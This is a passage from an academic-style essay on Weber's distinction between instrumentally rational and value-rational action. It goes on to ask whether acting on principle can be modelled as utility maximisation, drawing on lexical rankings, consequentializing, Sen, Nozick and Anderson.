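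An ideal type is useful for comparison. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, Weber would first work out what the traders would have done if they had been purely zweckrational, and then attribute the difference between that and what they did to emotion and error. Minner (2020), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Emotions*, points out that Weber insists this is only a method and doesn't imply that reason mostly governs people's lives. Talcott Parsons explains in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that the type describes how people would act if they met a standard perfectly, so it does contain a standard. But a sociologist can use it to measure how far the traders fell short without advising them to do better.

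Jon Elster, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (Turner, 2000), objects that someone who looked only for deviations from the rational course might miss two irrational influences that cancel each other out. He cites evidence that people in general exaggerate the risks of smoking, but that smokers also play them down to suit themselves. Smokers therefore have more accurate beliefs than non-smokers, though not more rational ones.

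### Weighing ends as well as means

According to Weber, people act in an instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) way when they weigh the end, the means and the side effects. They compare different means to the end, compare the end with the side effects, and compare possible ends with one another.

*Zweckrational* action requires much more than means-end coherence. Suppose Ada works out only that she must register by Friday, and registers. She is coherent, but to be *zweckrational* she would also have to consider the debts she will run up, the years she won't spend with her family, and whether some other career matters more to her. She might then give up medicine. Translators often write "instrumentally rational" for *zweckrational*, but the German term also covers deliberation about ends. Minner considers the usual translations misleading.

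Weber may be partly responsible for the confusion of his two terms with means and ends. In a footnote to the translation, Parsons observes that the meaning of both terms shifts away from Weber's definitions as the book goes on. *Zweckrational* comes to refer mainly to the choice of means, and of ends that are themselves means to something else, such as money. *Wertrational* comes to refer to a person's ultimate ends, whether or not the person holds them absolutely.

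Instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) action doesn't have to be selfish. Elster finds a passage in which Weber comes close to equating it with self-interest, but his definition doesn't require this. Someone who wants to help strangers and gives to whichever charity will do the most good fits the definition well.

The definition barely covers the beliefs people start from, which Elster considers a serious omission. If a man wants to kill someone and believes the best way is to stick a pin through a doll, then sticking the pin through the doll is a good choice of means, given his belief. But we would hardly call him rational, because the belief is so badly founded.

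Elster makes the same complaint about Weber's most famous example, the Protestants who worked hard to feel certain of their salvation. They believed that God had already decided whom to save, so their work could only be a sign that he had chosen them. Weber treats them as models of rationality, while Elster thinks they confused a sign of salvation with a cause of it. Norkus classifies their choice as a special case of Newcomb's problem, and the resemblance is close, since the player in that problem also can't change what is already in the two boxes. If so, Elster's criticism will convince people who would take both boxes, but people who would take only one may side with the Protestants.

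### Two ways to settle a conflict between ends

Someone who weighs ends against each other needs some way to decide between them. Weber describes two.

People can decide by appealing to an absolute value. Suppose Ada has four free evenings a week and her friend is in trouble. If she thinks loyalty is an unconditional demand, she will spend as many evenings with her friend as the friend needs and fit her revision around them. Weber says such an action is instrumentally rational (zweckrational) only in its choice of means.

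Or people can treat their ends as wants they happen to have, rank them by urgency, and satisfy as many as they can in that order. Weber compares this to the economists' principle of marginal utility, which concerns how much a person would gain from a little more of something. Suppose a first evening of revision has an urgency of 10 for Ada, a second 7, a third 4 and a fourth 1, while a first evening with friends has an urgency of 6 and a second 3. If she has four evenings and always gives the next one to the more urgent want, she will revise on three and see her friends on one. She only has to compare the urgency of one more evening of each, and doesn't have to decide whether medicine is more important than friendship.

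Norkus argues that strictly rational action, as Weber describes it, is basically optimal choice in the marginal utility theory of his time, which assumed that people know the result of each option. According to Elster, Weber cares more about efficiency than consistency, and thinks in terms of goals, whereas modern economists think in terms of preferences. Weber's scale of urgency therefore seems closer to the realists' idea of utility as strength of desire than to the constructivists' idea of utility as a summary of preferences.

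Someone who settled every conflict by urgency would never have to consult a fundamental value. But Weber regards action with no relation to such values as only a limiting case, so he doesn't think zweckrational people have wants but no values. Weintraub (2005), in *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics*, likewise stresses that both rational types involve value choices and a conscious, systematic effort to fit actions to explicit ends.

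### Acting on a demand

In Weber's examples of value-rational action, people do what duty, honour, beauty, a religious calling, loyalty or a cause seems to require, whatever the consequences for themselves. They feel bound by a command or demand. He thinks people mostly act this way only to a slight extent, but often enough to justify treating it as a distinct type.

The point of both value-rational and affectual action lies in the act itself, not in a further result. A man who hits someone in a rage isn't trying to achieve anything by it. Bruno, unlike him, has worked out what he believes and consistently plans his conduct around it, so he might refuse to make shells as well as to fire them.

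Some values require more planning than others. Elster points out that people can obey "Thou shalt not kill" by not killing, so they have no means to choose. But if a man believes that honour obliges him to avenge an insult to his sister, and the offender has fled, he may need great ingenuity to find the offender. He reasons carefully about means, but he still sees revenge as a duty and not as a means to anything else. Elster adds that someone might also take revenge in a fit of anger, or to deter future attacks.

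Weber says that from the zweckrational point of view, value-rational action is always irrational, and the more absolute the value, the more irrational the action. This follows from the definitions. To be zweckrational, Bruno would have to weigh the end of not killing against the length of his sentence, his parents' distress and what will happen if his country loses. But if he were willing to weigh it, he wouldn't be treating it as an unconditional demand. He may know exactly what the consequences of refusing will be, but he doesn't let them affect his decision.

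Weber puts "irrational" in quotation marks and ties it to a point of view, so he isn't accusing Bruno of a mistake. Bruno could also criticize Anton, because Anton has no principle against killing and would presumably fight if the terms were good enough. *Max Weber's Types of Rationality* (Kalberg, 1980) treats the idea that very different ways of life may be rational as an axiom of Weber's work.

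Not every pacifist is value-rational. Someone whose goal is for as few people as possible to die in wars might refuse to fight in most wars because refusing usually helps, but enlist if fighting would shorten a particular war. This person cares about killing as much as Bruno does, but aims to reduce the number of killings, whereas Bruno believes that he himself must not kill.

### Schluchter's table

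The German sociologist Wolfgang Schluchter tried in 1979 to put the four types in order by asking what people consciously take into account in each. Etzrodt (2005), in *Advanced Modern Versions of Max Weber's Action Concepts*, reproduces the result:

| Type of action | Means | Ends | Values | Expected results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zweckrational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value-rational | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
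| Affectual | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Traditional | Yes | No | No | No |

On this reading, each type of action takes one fewer thing into account than the type above it, so zweckrational action is the most rational and traditional action the least. Bruno considers everything that Anton considers, except the consequences of his refusal.

The table helps separate Anton from Bruno, but its ranking is doubtful. Rainer Döbert objected that it relies on a paper Weber wrote in 1913 and neglects his later revisions. He also objected that it treats affectual action as involving reasoning about means and ends, which for Weber is a mark of rational action. The man who throws away his rifle has hardly chosen this as a means. Klaus Allerbeck thought that affectual and traditional action fall short of rationality for different reasons, so he drew up a table that doesn't rank them.

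In Döbert's table, zweckrational action involves means, ends and results but no values, while value-rational action involves means and values but neither ends nor results. Whether zweckrational action involves values seems to depend on how the person settles conflicts between ends. Schluchter's entry, which includes values, fits someone who appeals to an absolute value, and Döbert's fits someone who goes by urgency. Weber allows both, so neither entry is right for every case.

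### Two other pairs

Weber also distinguishes formal from substantive rationality, and Elster warns against confusing these with the two types of action. Formal and substantive rationality are mainly properties of institutions. A legal system is formally rational if judges decide cases by general rules that make their decisions predictable, and a business is formally rational if it keeps exact accounts of its capital. An institution is substantively rational if it systematically aims at some publicly defined result, such as a particular distribution of income.

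Substantive rationality therefore differs from value-rationality. A government that redistributes income is trying to produce a result, whereas Bruno acts without regard to results. We also can't infer people's motives from the rationality of the institution they work in. A tax official who applies the rules exactly may do so because she believes it is her duty, which is value-rational, or because she wants a promotion, which is instrumentally rational.

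Kalberg finds four kinds of rationality in Weber's historical writings: practical, theoretical, formal and substantive. These describe patterns in institutions, ways of life and whole civilisations, whereas the four types of action describe what guides a particular act. The two classifications are related, since people who live in a practically rational way, dealing with daily problems according to their interests, constantly use their capacity for zweckrational action. But someone can perform one zweckrational act without living that way. Philosophers now use "substantive rationality" differently, to mean responding to reasons.

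In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber also distinguishes an ethic of conviction from an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the consequences to God or to other people, while someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable consequences. Minner sees this as the same contrast as the one between the two rational types. The contrasts are similar, but the two ethics are views about how people ought to act, and people can hold either of them as an absolute value. A minister might believe that she has an unconditional duty to answer for what her decisions do to the country. She would then weigh the consequences of her decisions without reconsidering the duty itself, even if keeping to it ruined her.

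### Can reason decide between ultimate values?

In another lecture, *Science as a Vocation*, Weber compares conflicts between ultimate values to a war between gods. He suggests that no one could scientifically refute the Sermon on the Mount's command not to resist evil, though others hold that people must resist evil or share the blame when it wins. Bruno can use science to work out what his refusal will probably lead to, what means his principle requires and whether his other commitments fit it, but not to decide which ultimate value to serve.

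Hume would agree that reasoning can't settle the matter, but he would say this is because passions don't represent anything. Weber's claim is about people who have thought their values through and still disagree, and it doesn't depend on a theory of the passions. He presents the outcome as a choice they have to make, not a contest between impulses. Weber is also more willing than Hume to call Bruno's conduct rational, because Bruno has made his ultimate values explicit and planned his life around them.

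They are closer on motivation. Minner notes that Weber's instrumentally rational (zweckrational) people aspire to their ends and feel their needs, so Weber's account fits the principle, usually credited to Hume, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

Boudon (1999), in *La « rationalité axiologique »*, argues that Weber thought people have reasons for adopting values, contrary to the common view. He points out that Weber speaks of value-*rationality*, not of conformity to values, and puts it on the same level as instrumental rationality (*Zweckrationalität*). Weber also thought that sociologists explain people's actions and beliefs by understanding what they mean to those people. Boudon argues that if people held values for no reason, there would be nothing to understand.

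Boudon supports this with two of Weber's explanations of religious belief. Roman officials and soldiers were drawn to the cult of Mithras, whose followers advanced through ranks by initiation and whose god was himself subject to rules. This matched their conviction that a society needs a legitimate central authority, impersonal rules and a hierarchy based on tested ability. Peasants readily accepted magic because the weather seemed to them to obey capricious spirits rather than a single consistent will. Boudon concludes that people come to believe something is good or just in the same way they come to believe something is true, by having strong reasons they regard as objectively valid.

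In an earlier paper, Boudon says value-rationality may be one of Weber's most difficult concepts. He criticises scholars who infer from Nietzsche's influence on Weber that Weber considered values irrational.

Boudon seems right that Weber looked for people's reasons and found them. But the examples explain why officials and peasants believed what they did, not which group was right. Both had reasons that seemed strong to them, and those reasons led them to different gods. It is also consistent to say that we can understand values that rest on no further reason. We can understand Bruno's refusal from his belief that he must never kill, even if neither he nor we can justify that belief by anything more basic. Boudon treats whether Weber himself held this theory of strong reasons as a minor question, so it may be best to take the theory as an alternative to Weber's view of ultimate conflicts.

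The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues more generally, in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), that Weber's account of how Western societies became more rational runs into contradictions, partly because it relies on too narrow a theory of action, centred on purposive rationality. As Ethical Politics' *The Roots of Critical Theory* explains, Habermas denies that rationality consists only in choosing efficient means. He thinks rational people can also give others reasons for what they believe and do.

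Weber's zweckrational people weigh ends as well as means, so "choosing efficient means" is too narrow a description of his definitions. But the definitions leave out what Habermas considers another form of rational action, trying to reach an understanding with others. Suppose Bruno has to explain himself to a tribunal. If he is zweckrational about the hearing, he will treat the members' opinions as facts to work with and say whatever is most likely to persuade them. If he is value-rational, he will state his principle and accept the consequences. Neither description covers a Bruno who listens to the tribunal's objections to find out whether his principle is sound.

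### Are the two types distinct?

Minner doubts that zweckrational and value-rational action are separate types. To weigh consequences, Anton has to judge some of them better than others, so he relies on values too. Bruno also has an end, which is to avoid killing, and he may have to choose means to it. Minner argues that the real difference is in how they reason about what to do, because Anton looks at consequences and Bruno at what a rule requires.

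Experiments with the ultimatum game show how hard it can be to classify an action. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If they refuse, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer. In many societies, however, people often refuse low offers, and proposers usually offer close to half. Someone who turns down a tenth of the money might be angry, might believe that nobody should put up with unfairness, or might have weighed fairness against the money and decided that fairness mattered more. We would have to know how this person would respond to other offers, and why, to tell which.

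Minner's criticism succeeds against anyone who thinks zweckrational action is free of values, as Weber sometimes seems to, but it does less damage to the distinction itself. Anton and Bruno may both value not killing, but only Anton is willing to trade it for something else, and Minner keeps this difference under another name. Parsons also thinks the main difference is whether people weigh several ends against one another or pursue a single absolute value regardless of the consequences. Norkus considers whether we could treat value-rational action as a special case of zweckrational action, for example by letting one value take priority over everything else.

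### Weber's pair and the modern contrast

It would be convenient if Weber's pair matched the modern contrast, with zweckrational action corresponding to consistency and value-rational action to substantive constraints on what people value. Some cases show that they don't correspond:

| Case | Weber's type | Consistent? | Objectionable values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller weighs cost against time and goes to Alaska by sea | Zweckrational | Yes | No |
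| A man books an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Wednesday | Zweckrational | Yes | Yes, according to Parfit |
| Students weigh salary against vacation and rank the same two jobs in opposite ways | Zweckrational | No | No |
| Bruno refuses to fight, whatever the cost | Value-rational | Yes | Probably not |
| A man tracks down and kills someone because honour demands it | Value-rational | Yes | Yes, on most views |
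| A man thinks he must never lie and never break a promise, and has promised to lie | Value-rational | No | Probably not |

One reason for the mismatch is that Weber uses his types to explain conduct, while consistency and substantive constraints are standards for criticising it. Calling the avenger value-rational means only that he acts on what he believes honour demands, not that honour really demands it or that anyone should care about honour. A substantive constraint would have to settle whether he is right to care about it.

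The two distinctions also apply to different things. Weber classifies actions, including deliberate omissions. Ada neither registers nor decides not to, so she may have done nothing he could classify, yet she is inconsistent because she lacks an intention. The man with the Tuesday operation could also be irrational, in Parfit's view, before he had done anything about it.

The two distinctions also differ in whether their alternatives exclude each other. Insofar as Bruno treats his principle as absolute, he is value-rational about it and can't also be instrumentally rational about it, because that would mean weighing it against other ends. But a person can both be consistent and have acceptable values, and philosophers who believe in substantive constraints usually want both.

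Weber's claim about the war between the gods bears on the modern dispute, but his typology of action does not. He claimed that reason can't decide between ultimate values. If so, it can hardly require people to hold some of them and give up others. Parfit could reject Weber's claim and still use his four types of action to explain why young men refuse to fight.

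## Can acting on principle be described as maximising utility?

We could count Bruno's refusal to fight as a kind of maximising if we could write down a utility function that puts one value above everything else. This is easier to try with a simpler principle. Clara will not lie, whatever she could gain. Otherwise her preferences are ordinary, and she prefers more money to less.

### A very large penalty

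The obvious way to describe a principle against lying in terms of utility is to give lying a large negative utility. Suppose each dollar is worth 1 to Clara and a lie is worth −1,000,000. She would then refuse $900,000 to tell a lie but accept $1.1 million. However large we made the penalty, some sum of money would exceed it.

Someone who maximises utility will accept a small enough chance of lying in return for enough money, even if extra money eventually stops mattering to her. Suppose she assigns lying a penalty of 1,000,000, and no amount of money is worth more than 1,000 to her. No bribe would then persuade her to lie. But if a job would make her as rich as she could wish, with a 1 in 2,000 chance that she will end up lying to a customer, the expected penalty is only 500, so she takes the job.

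Making the penalty infinite doesn't help. A 1% chance of lying and a 99% chance would both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so Clara would have no reason to prefer the 1% chance.

### Honesty above everything else

We could instead let Clara compare options first by how many lies she expects to tell, and consider money only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexical ranking, because dictionaries likewise use the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence, but it violates the continuity axiom. Take three outcomes:

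- X: Clara is honest and gets $100.
- Y: Clara is honest and gets nothing.
- Z: Clara lies and gets $100.

She prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between Y and the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z. If p is 1, the lottery is just X, which she prefers to Y. If p is even slightly below 1, she might lie, so she prefers Y. No value of p makes her indifferent, so her choices don't maximise the average of any utility function.

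No single scale of real numbers could represent her ranking, even if we didn't take averages. For each chance of lying q, "q and $100" must get a higher number than "q and nothing", which leaves a gap between the two. The gaps for different values of q can't overlap, because she prefers any option with a smaller chance of lying to any option with a larger one. Every gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, each must contain a different one. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there aren't enough fractions for all the gaps. We therefore need two numbers for each option.

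It isn't obvious that Clara is irrational for violating continuity, but the lexical ranking would make her life very strange. She would give up everything she owned to make a one-in-a-million chance of lying slightly smaller. Since nearly everything she does affects this chance a little, she would hardly ever consider anything else. Most people who refuse to lie don't spend their lives minimising the chance that they will.

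### One lie now or five later

Suppose Clara could tell one lie today to avoid a situation next week in which she would tell five. Both methods described so far count all her lies alike, so they favour lying today. But someone who thinks lying is wrong may well refuse.

To represent this refusal, we have to include who lies and when in the outcome. The utilities we assign today could be −10 for a lie Clara tells today and −1 for each of her later lies. Lying today then has a utility of −10, while the five later lies total −5, so she refuses. If she would refuse however many later lies were at stake, we have to give avoiding a lie today lexical priority over avoiding later ones, which again violates continuity.

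This utility function also has to change every day. On Monday, Clara would rather tell one lie on Tuesday, with a disutility of 1, than five lies later in the week. On Tuesday, that lie has a disutility of 10, so she refuses to tell it. On Monday she would therefore have a reason to get someone to pressure her into lying the next day, which the axioms allow but which is odd for a person of principle.

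The same problem arises between people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe ought to keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are presumably worse than one, so no impartial ranking of outcomes will imply that Abe should keep his. We need a ranking specific to Abe, which we might justify by his special responsibility for his own promises.

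### Recasting moral theories as rankings

Some philosophers want to do this for morality in general, which they call "consequentializing". According to consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, suggests taking whatever a rival theory uses to decide which acts are right and using it to rank outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as part of a bad outcome. To capture an absolute prohibition, James Dreier gives broken promises a lexically prior weight, as we did with Clara's lies. Portmore argues that we can recast any plausible moral theory in this way.

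Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some familiar theories resist. He takes consequentialism to require exactly one ranking of possible worlds, such that the right acts are always those that lead to the best available world. He proves that a theory meets this requirement if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which options are right doesn't depend on who is choosing. A theory violates this if it forbids Abe to break one promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs.
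- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right. A theory that absolutely forbids both lying and breaking promises violates this when someone has promised to lie.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance permits any outcome with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options contain 120, 100 and 80 units of well-being, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. Replacing the 120 with 60 lowers the cut-off to 80, so 100 and 80 are both right.

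The natural reply about agent neutrality is to give each person their own ranking. Brown considers combining these into one large ranking of pairs, each consisting of a world and a person. Nobody has to choose between one world for Abe and another for Clara, so we could rearrange such pairs without affecting what anyone ought to do, and many rankings would therefore fit the theory. This is a problem for people who think there is a single thing, the good, that everyone ought to promote. It is less of a problem for describing Clara, since we need only her ranking. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* goes further and argues that even an agent-neutral theory can include such prohibitions, if people assess outcomes in the first person.

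Dreier replies that theories that allow dilemmas are implausible anyway. Others would capture dilemmas with a cyclic ranking, in which every option is worse than some alternative, but no utility function can represent such a ranking.

Brown leaves uncertainty aside and doesn't require rankings to be numerical. A theory that ranks worlds first by how few lies they contain, and then by how happy people are, therefore passes his test even though it violates continuity. But a ranking of outcomes isn't enough for philosophers such as Seth Lazar, who recasts his moral theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when people don't know what their acts will lead to.

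### Does the ranking give the agent's reason?

Suppose someone thinks lying is wrong because God forbids it in the Ten Commandments. We can imitate this view by ranking outcomes where people keep the commandments above outcomes where they don't. The two theories forbid the same acts but explain the prohibition differently. If the believer decided that God permits lying, she would no longer object to it, whereas someone who accepted the ranking for its own sake still would.

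The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can also recast theories in the opposite direction. A follower of Kant who thinks that right acts show respect for humanity could add that an act shows respect if and only if it maximises pleasure. The theory would then give utilitarian verdicts in Kantian language. So even if a ranking matches Clara's choices, that is no evidence that she chose because of the ranking.

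Dreier thinks that theories with the same verdicts differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether we should recast a theory as a separate question, and a more important one than whether we can. W. D. Ross had already objected that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break them. If so, the ranking of outcomes depends on the prohibition and can't explain it.

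Christopher Howard gives a more recent version of this objection. In his example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. It seems you should refuse because of the sixth person's value, which forbids using them as a mere means. But if your reason has to come from what you ought to prefer, it seems to be a rather self-indulgent wish to avoid killing someone yourself. Portmore can answer the charge of self-indulgence by replying that the sixth person's value gives you a reason to prefer not killing them, and that this preference then gives you a reason not to do it. But if that person's value can give you a reason to prefer something, it is hard to see why it can't directly give you a reason to act.

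Clara may refuse to lie because she owes people the truth, or because she wants a spotless record. The same utility function could represent her preferences in either case. Constructivists about utility can accept this, since they don't claim that the function describes her motive.

### Sen's commitment

Amartya Sen thinks economists lose something important when they describe people by a single ranking. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid 2005) explains that his article *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If hearing about it makes you feel no worse, but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006),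 Sen complains that economists expect one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral opinions and choices. He says that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if they have no use for the distinctions between these.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the distinctions matter. A sheriff offers two prisoners the same terms. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both confess, each serves ten. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves twelve. Each prisoner serves two years less by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve ten. If both had followed a rule of not betraying a partner, each would have served two.

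An economist could object that prisoners who stay silent must prefer silence, all things considered. We could then include the commitment in their preferences, and nobody would ever choose against a preference. Sen answers that a ranking that includes the commitment describes only how they act. To explain why both do better by following the rule, we also need the preference for less time in prison that they had all along. With only one ranking, we couldn't say what Clara gives up when she refuses a bribe.

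This seems right, but according to Peacock, Sen also makes the bolder claim that we need not attribute to an agent any goal behind her choices, whether her own welfare or someone else's. One could reply that a prisoner who stays silent at least has the goal of staying silent. Sen could accept a goal in that thin sense, in which people who run for the sake of running have the goal of running, because it doesn't make silence a means to any result.

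### Nozick's symbolic utility

In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Robert Nozick tries to accommodate principles by changing what people maximise. He suggests that when people adopt a principle such as "never eat snacks between meals", they let each snack stand for all the others. Eating one then seems as bad as eating them all, which helps people resist. More generally, an act can symbolise something people value without causing it. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma might symbolise being a cooperative person, and the act then takes on some of the value of being such a person.

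Nozick combines this symbolic utility with two kinds of expected utility. Causal expected utility (CEU) depends on what an act would bring about, and evidential expected utility (EEU) on what outcomes one would expect upon learning that one had done it. In Newcomb's problem, causal reasoning favours taking both boxes and evidential reasoning favours taking one. Nozick thinks few people fully trust either. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, evidential reasoning favours taking one box as long as the visible box holds less than $980,000, if utility is proportional to money. Many people who would leave $1,000 behind would hesitate to leave $900,000. Equally, many who would take both boxes for the extra $1,000 wouldn't do so for an extra $1. He therefore gives each kind of reasoning a weight, and defines the decision-value of an act A as

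DV(A) = W꜀ × CEU(A) + Wₑ × EEU(A) + Wₛ × SU(A),

where SU is symbolic utility and the Ws are the weights. Suppose Clara's weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Lying would bring her 50 on both the causal and the evidential measure and has no symbolic utility, so its decision-value is 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 30. Refusing would bring her nothing but has a symbolic utility of 100, so its decision-value is 0.4 × 100 = 40, and she refuses.

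Nozick treats symbolic utility as a separate term, rather than adding it to the utility of each outcome, because what an act symbolises depends on the whole situation, including the options the person turned down and the other player's options. Staying silent symbolises cooperation only because confessing would have led to a better outcome for the person. Symbolic utility also needn't shrink in proportion to probability, since a one-tenth chance of reaching a goal may not symbolise the goal at all. We could still include the whole situation in the description of each outcome, but without limits on such redescription, any set of choices would satisfy the axioms.

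Nozick's reply is convincing, but his formula doesn't fit Clara. If lying brought her 100 instead of 50, its decision-value would be 60 and she would lie. The formula suits someone whose principles count for a lot but can be outweighed. Nozick also offers no theory of what the weights should be, and he warns that people may cling to a symbol after it has stopped doing any good. He suggests that some anti-drug measures survive because they symbolise reducing drug use, even if they don't reduce it.

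### Anderson's expressive theory

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that we primarily value people, animals and things, and usually care about states of affairs only because of this. Someone who loves her brother wants him to recover from an illness because she loves him, not because she values the state of affairs in which he is well. On this theory, we act rationally when our actions adequately express attitudes that it makes sense to have, such as love, respect or admiration.

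This gives Clara a better reason than the rankings did. She respects the person she is talking to, and lying to him wouldn't express respect, even if it prevented five lies to other people. She needn't think the world is better if he hears the truth than if the other five do.

A consequentialist could answer that Clara wants as much respect in the world as possible, but someone with that aim would lie to one person to secure respect for five. To avoid this result, we would have to rank disrespect shown by Clara today as worse than disrespect shown by anyone else, and we would know to do so only because we already understood what respect requires of her. Anderson's defenders can therefore say that a ranking may match Anderson's theory without replacing it.

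A more serious worry is who decides what an action expresses. Adrian Piper explains in *The Problem of Moral Justification* that Anderson thinks people have to follow shared norms to express an attitude, so that others can recognise it. But shared norms can be terrible. A duellist who kills a man over an insult may be expressing his regard for honour exactly as his society expects. A review, also titled *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995), argues that Anderson's social account of rationality can't rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies.

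Anderson can reply that an attitude must make sense as well as be expressed in the right way, and that people can criticise one another's attitudes and norms. This lets her condemn racist contempt, but only by judging what is worth valuing. Her theory therefore shows how someone can act for a reason without aiming at a result, but it relies on more than consistency to do so.

### Limits on what to maximise

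We can describe Clara more simply by removing the options her principle forbids and letting her choose the best of the rest, as with the polite guest and the last apple. If a question has three possible answers and one is a lie, she ranks only the other two. We then don't have to assign a number to her principle, and her preferences among the remaining options can satisfy all four axioms.

This also helps with risk. If Clara knows she would refuse to lie when the time came, nobody can offer her a real lottery in which she might deliberately lie. She may still worry about lying in a panic. She can treat this like other misfortunes, giving it a finite negative utility and accepting a small chance of it to get a good job. She would then refuse every lie she is considering now without organising her whole life around avoiding lies she might tell later.

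Means-end coherence, at least on the wide reading, leaves her the same freedom, because she can give up any end that only a lie would serve. Piper goes further in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, arguing that efficiency is itself a value and that people can rationally reject it in favour of another, such as trustworthiness.

But if Clara also had an absolute rule against breaking promises and had promised to lie, she would have to revise at least one of these rules to be consistent. She could make an exception either for promises to lie or for lies she has promised to tell.
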